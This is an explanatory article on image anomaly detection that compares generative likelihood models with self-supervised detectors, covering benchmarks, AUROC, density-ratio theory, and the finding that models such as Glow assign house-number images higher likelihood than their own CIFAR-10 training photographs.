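# Generative and self-supervised anomaly detection on images: why likelihood models fell behind and whether the gap will close

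## What are the two kinds of detector, and how are they compared?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that differ markedly from normal ones. Manufacturers use it to find damaged products, and doctors use it to find signs of disease in scans. When the observations are images, engineers usually train a neural network on normal images alone. The trained detector gives each new image a number called an anomaly score, and a high score marks the image as unlike the training set.

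A generative detector takes its anomaly score from a model trained to represent or generate normal images. A self-supervised detector takes its score from a network trained on a made-up task whose answers require no human labeling, such as predicting how far a program has rotated a photograph.

Neither kind of detector is trained on anomalies. Faults and diseases are rare, so examples are scarce. More examples would not solve the problem, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. A factory with photographs of twenty kinds of scratch would still have none of a new kind of fault. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies therefore seldom represent the whole class.

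Ruff and colleagues define anomalies by probability. If normal images come from a distribution with density p⁺(x), where x is the list of an image's pixel values, then anomalies are the images for which p⁺(x) is at or below some small threshold τ. An image drawn from the distribution that produced the training images is in-distribution, and an image drawn from any other is out-of-distribution (OOD). Nobody knows p⁺ for real photographs, so a detector must either estimate it or find a substitute. The anomaly score only ranks images. To get a decision, the user sets a cut-off, such as the score that 5% of new normal images exceed, and accepts that rate of false alarms.

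The vocabulary varies between research communities. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five neighbouring problems, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and OOD detection, partly by whether the system must also sort the normal images into classes. The methods for these problems overlap heavily. However, much work on OOD detection starts from a classifier trained with human labels, which matters when comparing results because this gives the detector more information than a set of unlabelled normal images would.

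### Low-level and semantic anomalies

A low-level anomaly is a fault in texture, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, while a semantic anomaly is an image that is abnormal because of what it shows, such as a dog among photographs of cats. Ruff and colleagues use the second example to explain why semantic anomalies are hard to detect. Pixel by pixel, a white cat can resemble a white dog more closely than it resembles other cats, so a detector that compares pixels will miss the dog. To catch it, the detector needs features that represent things like whiskers and slit pupils, and it has to learn them without labels.

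A detector that does well on one kind of anomaly will not necessarily do well on the other. The detector in *AnomalyDINO* (2024) compares small patches of a test image with patches from normal reference images. It can find a bent wire in a cable because the patches showing the bend have no good match. Another fault is a cable with two blue wires, where a normal cable has three wires of different types. Each patch of that cable looks like part of a normal one, and the detector did no better than guessing.

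Which kind of anomaly matters depends on the application. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that semantic anomalies are the ones of practical interest. In their view, a recognition system should ignore a change of camera or image compression but raise an alarm at an unfamiliar object. They add that what counts as semantic depends on context. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises beds should ignore the kitchen. Their argument assumes that the task is object recognition, so it hardly applies to carpet inspection, where the inspector is looking for flaws in texture.

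### Generative detectors

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, so that it can produce new examples. Many such models can also compute the density p(x) of a given image, called the image's likelihood. The obvious anomaly score is −log p(x), which rises as the image becomes less probable under the model. Training usually adjusts the network to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training images.

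Densities are hard to model because they must integrate to one. A network can easily output a positive number for any image, but to turn those numbers into a density, we must divide them by their integral over all possible images. This integral is intractable for most high-dimensional data, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats it as the central problem behind the variety of generative models. Three families of models avoid computing it directly and still provide a usable likelihood.

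An autoregressive model reads the image as a sequence and predicts each value from the values before it. The chain rule of probability then gives

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) describes models that go through an image row by row and output a probability for each of the 256 levels a colour value can take. Each of these distributions sums to one by construction, so their product does too, and the likelihood is exact. The convolutional version, PixelCNN, hides later pixels from each prediction with masks. It can evaluate all the distributions for an existing image in parallel, but it generates new images one pixel at a time.

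A variational autoencoder (VAE) explains each image by a hidden code z, usually a short vector. A decoder network turns a code into a distribution over images, p(x | z), and the likelihood of an image is the average of p(x | z) over all codes. That average is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, added a second network, the encoder, which outputs a distribution q(z | x) over the codes likely to have produced a given image. The two networks together yield a lower bound:

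log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where E averages over codes drawn from q. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image from its code. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution strays from the fixed distribution p(z) from which new codes come. Training raises the bound, and a detector can use the bound in place of the likelihood.

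A normalising flow is an invertible network f that maps an image to a vector z of the same size, trained so that normal images land where a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian, would put them. The rule for changing variables gives the likelihood exactly:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|, with z = f(x).

The second term corrects for stretching. If the map spreads the neighbourhood of an image over twice the volume, the density at that image doubles. Determinants of large matrices generally take a lot of computation, so designers choose layers whose matrix of derivatives is triangular, which reduces the logarithm of the determinant to a sum over the diagonal. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) introduced such a flow, which became a common test subject because its likelihoods and samples were good enough.

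A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, against a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. It gives no likelihood, because training compares only samples and the generator has no inverse from which to compute an image's density. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes a separate sampling procedure to estimate likelihoods for such models. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds Gaussian noise to images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

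Detectors in this family can also base the anomaly score on reconstruction error instead of likelihood. The model rebuilds the test image, and the error is the difference between the image and the rebuilt version. With a GAN, rebuilding means searching for the noise vector whose output is closest to the image. The method assumes that a model trained on normal images will rebuild unseen normal images well and abnormal ones badly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption and then questions it.

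### Bits per dimension

Raw log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so researchers usually divide by the number of pixel values D and report

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D.

A lower number of bits per dimension means that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and bits per dimension is the average number of bits that a lossless compression scheme built on the model would need for each one. A model that treats all 256 levels as equally likely needs 8 bits. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, van den Oord and colleagues list 4.70 for a multivariate Gaussian and report 3.14 for PixelCNN and 3.00 for their best model. Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.35 for Glow.

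Small differences on this scale correspond to large differences in probability. The 0.14-bit difference between 3.14 and 3.00 adds up to about 430 bits over a whole image, so the better model assigns a typical test image a likelihood about 2⁴³⁰ times higher.

Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density can grow without limit by concentrating on those values. The standard remedy is to add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to each value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the log-likelihood of the noisy data is then, on average, a lower bound on that of a proper discrete model. This keeps flows and autoregressive models roughly comparable.

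Theis and colleagues also show that a model can have a good log-likelihood even when almost all its samples are worthless. Mixing a good model with white noise, so that 99% of its samples are noise, lowers the log-likelihood of any image by at most log 100. That is about 4.61 nats, or roughly 0.002 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. They conclude that a generative model needs testing on the job it is meant to do. A detector's job is to separate anomalies from normal images, and bits per dimension averaged over normal test images does not measure that.

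### Self-supervised detectors

Self-supervision means training a network on labels or pairings that a program makes from the images. The training exercise is called the pretext task. In rotation prediction, the program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. Other pretext tasks use pairings to train the network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar outputs for copies of different photographs.

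These exercises are useful for the representation the network learns, rather than for the answers. The representation is the vector of features that the network computes from an image on the way to its answer. To tell whether a horse is upside down, the network needs some information about where the horse's head and legs are, so the features tend to reflect the content of the image. Ahmed and Courville provide indirect evidence of this. Adding rotation prediction as a second task when they trained ordinary object classifiers raised accuracy from 95.87% to 96.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.51% to 88.98% on STL-10, another set of object photographs.

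A detector can use such a network to compute an anomaly score in two main ways. It can measure how well the network performs the pretext task on the test image, as the geometric-transformation method does, because performance is expected to drop on unfamiliar content. Or it can measure how far the image's representation is from those of the training images.

Researchers call these detectors discriminative because the network learns to predict an image's label, p(label | x), and never has to model p(x). The invented labels also solve a problem peculiar to anomaly detection, where a classifier trained only on normal images can score perfectly in training by answering "normal" to everything. Salehi and colleagues describe this collapse in Deep SVDD, which pulls the representations of all normal images towards a single point and, after long enough training, maps every input to that point, normal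 or not. Four rotations give the network four classes to separate, so it can't score well by always giving the same answer.

### The two test designs

Most published comparisons reuse a handful of public datasets that their makers built for other purposes.

| Dataset | What the images show |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, in grey |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing, in grey, in the same format as MNIST |
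| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in the same style, of 100 other kinds of object |
| SVHN | House numbers cropped from street photographs |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities |

A one-vs-rest test uses a single dataset. The experimenter trains a detector on one class, such as the cats in CIFAR-10, and treats the other nine classes as anomalies. This is repeated for every class, and papers usually report the average of the ten results. All the images come from the same collection and have the same size and similar processing, so the anomalies are semantic and the detector has to rely mostly on content to find them.

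A dataset-pair test trains the detector on one whole dataset and treats another as anomalous. For example, the detector may train on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the anomalies, or on Fashion-MNIST with MNIST. The normal images are varied, and the anomalies may differ from them in colour, sharpness and background as well as in content. The difficulty depends on the pair; CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is a near-OOD test because the two sets share a style but differ in what they depict.

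Ahmed and Courville object to both designs. They argue that in many dataset pairs, low-level statistics are enough to tell the two sets apart, and they found that trivial baselines do reasonably well on the standard benchmarks. A high score may therefore reflect differences in how the photographs were collected or resized. Some pairs also share classes. Tiny ImageNet, a popular source of anomalies for CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Ahmed and Courville also argue that the anomalies in one-vs-rest tests are too obviously different, such as lorries when the normal class is cats. A real user with a single normal class usually wants to catch subtle variants of the same object.

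They recommend holding out one class at a time and training on all the others, and adding finer tests such as telling an unfamiliar species of spider from five familiar ones. Their objection to dataset pairs is the more serious one for comparing the two kinds of detector, because a method that responds only to texture or colour could do very well on some pairs and fail completely on others. Results from held-out classes and from dataset pairs are not interchangeable, even when both are labelled CIFAR-10.

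### AUROC

Nearly all these tests report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal images wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves across its whole range. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal image.

Suppose a detector outputs normality values, which are anomaly scores with the sign reversed, so that higher means more normal. Three normal images get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three anomalies get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a normal image with an anomaly, and a pair is in the right order if the normal image has the higher value. The images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three anomalies, which gives six correct pairs. The image at 0.4 scores higher than the anomalies at 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than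 the one at 0.7, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The AnomalyDINO detector scored 50.2%, or 0.502, on the miswired cable. A score well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate anomalies as more normal than the normal images. Only the order of the images counts, so a generative detector gets the same score whether it ranks them by likelihood, log-likelihood or bits per dimension, as long as the images are the same size and the sign is right.

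AUROC also doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so Ahmed and Courville instead report average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are genuine across all cut-offs. For example, a detector might catch 90% of anomalies and wrongly flag 5% of normal images. If anomalies and normal images are equally common, about 95% of its alarms are genuine. If one image in a hundred is anomalous, 10,000 images yield 90 genuine alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% are genuine. The AUROC is the same in both cases. This insensitivity is useful for comparing detectors across benchmarks, though. In a one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10, anomalies outnumber normal images by nine to one, the reverse of almost any real application, and that artificial ratio would affect average precision but not AUROC.

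## Why would a probability model be the right tool?

Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addressed the difficulty of showing that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. Inputs unlike the training data were a likely source of errors, so Bishop proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and rejecting any new input where that density was too low. He tested the method on a system that monitored oil flow through pipelines.

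### Density level sets

A user who adopts Bishop's rule still has to decide how low is too low. Ruff and colleagues describe the choice in terms of density level sets. For a false-alarm rate α, the level set is the smallest region that contains at least 1 − α of the normal probability:

C = {x : p(x) > τ}, with the threshold τ chosen to give the rate α.

For a standard bell curve and α = 5%, the region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. The threshold τ is a density of about 0.058, compared with 0.399 at the peak. With images, the user sets τ from the densities of new normal images.

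The requirement that the region be the smallest one matters because infinitely many regions contain 95% of a bell curve, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The values below 1.645 are one such region. Another is everything outside a thin strip from −0.063 to 0.063, and a detector built on that region would flag only the values nearest the peak. All of these detectors raise false alarms at the same 5% rate, so normal data alone give no reason to prefer one, and any preference has to come from a belief about where anomalies fall.

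### The density-ratio argument

Suppose that anomalies had a known density q(x). Flagging a region of images then has a cost, which is the share of normal images in it, and a benefit, which is the share of anomalies in it. If two regions each contain 5% of normal images, and one contains 10% of anomalies while the other contains 60%, a user who can afford 5% false alarms should flag the second. The general rule is to flag images in order of the ratio

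p(x) / q(x),

starting with the lowest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, establishes that no other rule catches more anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

If q is uniform, with the same value c everywhere, the ratio becomes p(x)/c, which ranks images exactly as p(x) does. Thresholding the density is then the best possible test. This also explains the preference for the smallest region, because when anomalies are spread evenly, the share that a detector misses is proportional to the volume of the region it accepts.

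Bishop had already derived the decision rule for uniform anomalies. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the same assumption makes the density of normal images, p, the optimal score by AUROC. Their proof also covers any anomaly density q that depends only on p, provided the ratio q/p falls as p rises. This includes uniform anomalies and anomalies with q proportional to the square root of p, which are somewhat more common where normal images are common. If q were proportional to p², anomalies would be concentrated in the densest regions even more than normal images are, and a detector that thresholds p would rank images in exactly the wrong order.

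The proof assumes that p is known, so it guarantees nothing about a density estimated by a network. Järve and colleagues present the proof as a justification in principle, then test densities of a network's representations rather than of pixels.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, had reached a related result by treating the problem as classification. Mix normal examples with artificial ones from a reference distribution μ, and let h(x) be the density of the normal data relative to μ. If the mixture contains ρ artificial examples for each normal one, the probability that an example at x is normal is

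h(x) / (h(x) + ρ).

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) is greater than ρ. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the two groups therefore estimates a density level set without modelling the density. Steinwart and colleagues stress that the definition of an anomaly depends on μ as well as the threshold, and that many popular density methods implicitly use a uniform μ. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) examines whether artificial examples from some other distribution would represent real anomalies better.

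### Practical attractions

A density model needs no human labels, and its user can change the false-alarm rate after training by moving the cut-off. It also reduces an image to one quantity with a clear meaning, although raw densities are hard to interpret. *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2013) gives the peak density of a standard Gaussian as 0.0635 in three dimensions and 0.0016 in seven, so a density that is low in three dimensions can be high in seven. The paper instead uses the probability that a random normal example has a density no higher than the one observed. A value of 0.01 means that one normal example in a hundred is at least this unusual, whatever the dimension.

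Their application was monitoring hospital patients, where sensors fail and readings go missing. A probabilistic model can handle these gaps in a principled way by averaging over the possible values of the missing readings.

A more recent argument for modelling the inputs rests on the weaknesses of classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise detectors that rely on the features or uncertainty of a classifier trained with human labels. Such a classifier learns what separates cats from dogs, and it may be confident about an image that shows neither. A density model is more direct, since it estimates how common such an image is among normal ones. Li and colleagues criticise supervised classifiers, but a network trained to predict how far an image has been rotated could in principle be just as confident about the angle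 of an unfamiliar object.

### Solving a harder problem than necessary

Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the support vector machine, advised against solving a more general problem than the task requires. A detector with a fixed false-alarm rate needs only one boundary between normal and anomalous images, but a density model estimates how probability varies everywhere, including deep inside the normal region, where the variation doesn't affect any decision.

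Ruff and colleagues explain that estimating a full density amounts to estimating the level sets for every value of α and then using only one of them. They say this approach generally requires the most examples, and too few can bias the result. One-class support vector machines follow Vapnik's advice by learning a boundary directly. In practice, that boundary often depends only on the training examples at the edge of the normal data. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that such methods make fewer assumptions about the data and are often more accurate than generative ones.

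The usual reply is that a single boundary is often not enough. A doctor with time to review twenty scans wants the twenty most suspicious ones, and a yes-or-no detector cannot rank scans. AUROC is also computed from a ranking. Ruff and colleagues accept that the density is more informative for this reason. But a ranking requires only the order of the densities, not their exact values, so Vapnik's objection still has some force.

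Some methods compromise between the two positions. Clifton and colleagues, for example, fit a separate distribution to the lowest density values, because the decision boundary usually lies in this tail. However, their method still starts by estimating a density for all the normal data, which is the difficult part for images.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a problem that would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect density model. An image file is one of many possible encodings of a scene. If a program re-encodes every image reversibly, no information is lost, and an anomaly should still be an anomaly. They propose as a principle that, under ideal conditions, a detector's results should not depend on the encoding, but the results of density-based detectors do.

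The reason is the correction for stretching that normalising flows also use. In one dimension, if u = f(x), then

density of u = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose x has density p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, so that values near 1 are the most common and values near 0 look anomalous. If u = x², dividing p(x) by the derivative of u gives a density of 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and no point looks more anomalous than another. If v = x³, the same calculation gives 2x/3x² = 2/(3x), which is highest near 0, so the ranking is reversed even though the data are the same and each formula is exact.

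The table shows the same two points in all three encodings. It also gives the ratio p/q, where q is the density of anomalies distributed uniformly in x, converted by the same rule.

| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.2 | Density at x = 0.8 | p/q at x = 0.2 | p/q at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| u = x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| v = x³ | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

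The ratio is still 2x after the change of coordinate because the stretching factor divides both densities and cancels. Thresholding the density of v goes wrong because it is optimal for anomalies spread evenly over v, and in the original coordinate those anomalies have density 3x², which is highest near 1. Choosing a coordinate system in which to threshold the density therefore amounts to choosing a distribution of anomalies.

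Le Lan and Dinh show that re-encoding the data can produce almost any ranking s(x). They stretch one coordinate locally by the factor p(x)/s(x), which makes the density in the new encoding exactly s(x). The ranking can change even if the distribution keeps its overall shape. In two or more dimensions, they can re-encode Gaussian data so that it still follows the same Gaussian, but one normal point and one anomaly swap densities. Mapping normal images to a Gaussian therefore does not determine which images are anomalous.

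Their pixel example involves no deliberate distortion. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones and one or two of a particular dark grey. White stands out to a human viewer, but the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001, so a perfect density model flags the grey pixels and passes the white ones. The grey pixels really are the rarest, but the example shows that human judgement also draws on other things, such as how different a colour looks from the rest.

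Le Lan and Dinh point out that camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling all shape pixel values for purposes unrelated to anomaly detection, though they accept that engineers do not choose encodings to mislead their detectors.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) give a stronger reply in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many samples they took. If the true density of house numbers is zero there, a perfect model separates the two sets completely, and a smooth change of coordinates keeps that density at zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest Gaussian noise would make the density positive everywhere, and that trained models spread some probability over all possible images anyway. The reply is therefore a better defence of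 perfect densities than of those from trained models, which have sometimes assigned higher density to house numbers than to their own training photographs.

The objection applies only partly to models such as PixelCNN, which assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values, because renaming the 256 levels does not change an image's probability. But someone still has to choose the number and spacing of the levels, and that choice determines which scenes produce identical files.

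### What a pixel likelihood assumes

Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumption explicit by scoring images with a ratio of two densities, the second of which, q, describes the expected anomalies. The ratio does not depend on the encoding, but someone has to supply q. Järve and colleagues suggest that it may always be possible to transform the data so that anomalies become uniformly distributed. Standard constructions do this if q has a reasonably simple shape, but building the transformation still requires knowing q.

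Zhang and colleagues prove that for any anomaly score computed from a single input, there is some distribution of anomalies on which the detector does no better than guessing. For example, if normal rolls come from a fair die, every face has probability 1/6. A loaded die that always lands on six produces rolls with the same probability under the fair model, so the likelihood of a single roll can't distinguish it from the fair die, even though the model is perfect. The theorem also covers self-supervised detectors, and it means that a ranking of detectors makes sense only for a stated family of anomalies.

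For likelihood on pixels, the implicit family is easy to describe. A uniform distribution over all arrays of pixel values produces coloured static, like an untuned television, and practically never a recognisable picture. It assigns every image 8 bits per dimension. If a model assigns an image b bits per dimension, then

log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] = (8 − b) × D,

where D is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image at 3.00 bits per dimension, the result is 15,360 bits in favour of the model over static. Ranking images by pixel likelihood is the best way to tell normal photographs from static.

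Ruff and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as a default for users who know nothing about their anomalies. They note that a more informed assumption can improve detection if it is accurate. Factory staff may know how a machine typically fails. Someone looking for dogs among photographs of cats knows that the anomalies will be photographs, which make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays.

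That knowledge matters because the condition from Järve and colleagues is unlikely to hold for such anomalies. A cat of a very rare breed and a dog might have equally low densities under a model of cats, but only the dog is likely to come from the distribution of anomalies. A cut-off on p(x) can't separate the two, but one on the ratio p(x)/q(x) can.

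## What happened when image likelihoods were tested?

By 2018, deep generative models were good enough to try Bishop's rule on photographs, and many researchers expected it to work. Panellists at a machine-learning workshop had suggested the approach in December 2017. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

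The same thing happened when they trained Glow on the clothing in Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

| Images given to the model | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from the other dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
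| One constant value | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between new CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image. The model therefore gives a typical house number a likelihood around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. Overfitting cannot account for this, because the gap between training and test photographs is only about 240 bits. Histograms showed the whole set of house numbers shifted towards higher likelihoods, so the difference in averages was not due to a few unusual images.

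Glow trained on the faces in CelebA also gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to faces. When trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, although the difference was modest for the two CIFAR sets. PixelCNN and a VAE failed on the same two pairs as Glow. These models compute likelihoods in quite different ways, so a flaw specific to normalising flows could not fully explain the failures.

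The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A model trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to SVHN images, and a model trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to clothing than to digits. Someone who tested only in this direction would have concluded that likelihood works well.

The last two rows of the table show the extremes. The CIFAR-10 model assigns a plain grey square a far higher likelihood than it assigns to any of the datasets, although such images are not typical of CIFAR-10. Random static gets 15.773 bits per dimension, much worse than the 8 bits of a uniform model. Likelihood therefore does separate photographs from static, the task it is theoretically best suited to.

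### Controls

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent term, log p(z), and a volume term that accounts for how the flow stretches space. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two separately. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, as it should be, but the volume term was so much higher that the total was higher too.

This made the volume term the likely cause. There was also a theoretical reason to suspect it. Training rewards a flow for increasing the volume term, which makes z more sensitive to small changes in the image, whereas most methods for making networks robust penalise such sensitivity.

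The researchers therefore built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, by replacing the layers that rescale values with layers that only shift them. The volume term could no longer affect the ranking, but house numbers still had higher likelihoods than the training photographs. The latent term must account for the entire difference, so house numbers land closer to the centre of the Gaussian than the photographs the flow was trained to put there.

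The researchers ran two further checks on whether the result was an accident of training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different random starting points gave almost the same result as using one model. They also tracked the bits per dimension of both datasets during training, and the curves never crossed, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

### The second-order analysis

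A one-dimensional example shows how data that a model has never seen can be more likely than its training data. Suppose the training data follow a standard bell curve and the model fits them perfectly. For any data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log density under this model is

−½ log(2π) − v/2.

The training data have a variance of v = 1 and an average log-likelihood of −1.42. Data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average −1.04. These data are more likely because they stay closer to the peak than the training data, which spread into the tails.

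Nalisnick and colleagues argue that house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 photographs in much the same way. Let p be the trained model, p* the distribution of training images and q the distribution of the other images. The other images are more likely on average when

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] > 0.

To find the sign of this difference, they replace log p(x) by a quadratic approximation around some image x₀:

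log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀).

Here g is the gradient of the log density at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the log density curves. Averaging over both distributions and subtracting removes log p(x₀). If the two datasets have the same mean image, then taking that image as x₀ removes the gradient term as well, because x − x₀ averages to zero. What remains is

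½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result depends only on the model's curvature and on how widely each dataset spreads.

The curvature is easy to work out for the constant-volume Glow. The volume term contributes none. The latent Gaussian, with variance σ², contributes −‖z‖²/(2σ²), which curves downwards everywhere. If we also treat the pixels as uncorrelated, the difference becomes

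−(1/2σ²) · Σ_c α_c² (V_q,c − V_p*,c).

The sum runs over the three colour channels. V is the variance of a channel, summed over all 1,024 pixel positions, and α_c combines the weights that the flow's convolutions apply to that channel. The factor in front is negative and the weights enter only as squares, so a dataset with less variance in every channel always gets the higher likelihood.

With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the three channel variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Inserting them gives

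(1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

which is positive for any weights that are not all zero. The underlying difference in spread is not dramatic. In the first channel, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 63 brightness levels out of 256 for CIFAR-10 and 56 for SVHN.

The formula fits several of the earlier observations. Retraining changes the weights but not the sign, which agrees with the ensemble and the training curves. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign, as in the experiments. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour datasets and SVHN the lowest, which matches the order of their likelihoods under the ImageNet model. A different latent distribution would not change the sign, as long as its log density also curves downwards.

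The researchers then changed the variance directly by pulling every pixel value in an image towards 128, the middle of the scale. This makes the image greyer but leaves its content recognisable. The likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Pulling the values all the way to 128 produces the plain grey square, which is about 8,800 bits more likely than an average CIFAR-10 test photograph. Greying is stronger evidence that variance affects likelihood than the comparison of datasets is, because house numbers differ from photographs in many ways besides variance.

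### What the analysis leaves unexplained

Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude. A quadratic approximation is accurate only near x₀, the average photograph, and real photographs lie far from it. The two mean images are nearly equal, but they differ by as much as 38 levels at some positions. The final formula treats neighbouring pixels as uncorrelated, although they are strongly correlated in photographs. It predicts only the direction of the gap. It also applies only to the constant-volume model, not to the ordinary Glow, the PixelCNN or the VAE that showed the same failure.

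In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019), Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that the expansion amounts to replacing the model with a single Gaussian, which discards a great deal. On CIFAR-10, a multivariate Gaussian needs 1.35 more bits per dimension than the full-sized Glow, which is more than the 1.075-bit gap the analysis tries to explain.

Their own experiments suggest that variance is only part of the explanation. They trained VAEs on two Fashion-MNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and replaced the usual Gaussian over codes with a mixture that had a separate peak for each class. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822, so the digits became much less likely. If this had happened only because each peak covers a narrower range of images, an ordinary VAE trained on sneakers alone should have shown a similar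 improvement, but it gave the digits an average of 1,578. The same change had little effect on Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

The bias has a different explanation in autoregressive models. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) attributes the bias of PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, mainly to how it predicts each pixel from nearby ones.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, a perfect model would reject house numbers however little they varied. The second-order analysis gives the direction of the error for a model that behaves like a Gaussian, but it leaves open why a network that can generate good images should behave like one when given a house number.

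### Other tests from 2018

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same failure and measured how it affected detection. With likelihood as the score, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.075 for detecting SVHN images, and a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of 0.423 for detecting MNIST images.

Reversing the sign of the score would raise 0.075 to 0.925, but it would also lower the same Glow model's results from 0.938 to 0.062 on small ImageNet photographs and from 1.00 to 0 on random noise. A user who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't know which sign to choose. Choi and colleagues instead proposed a corrected score that penalises disagreement among several models.

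They also flipped CIFAR-10 test photographs upside down and tested whether Glow's likelihood could be used to tell them from the originals. It scored 0.506, barely better than guessing, while a detector based on a classifier trained with human labels scored 0.842. Flipping a picture doesn't change its colours, contrast or variance, so variance can't explain this failure. The result suggests that Glow's likelihood reflects very little of what a photograph shows.

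Their VAE reconstructed clothing properly, but the digits came out barely recognisable. A person comparing the reconstructed images would have spotted the digits at once, yet the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction errors, which made up most of the likelihood, were similar for the two datasets.

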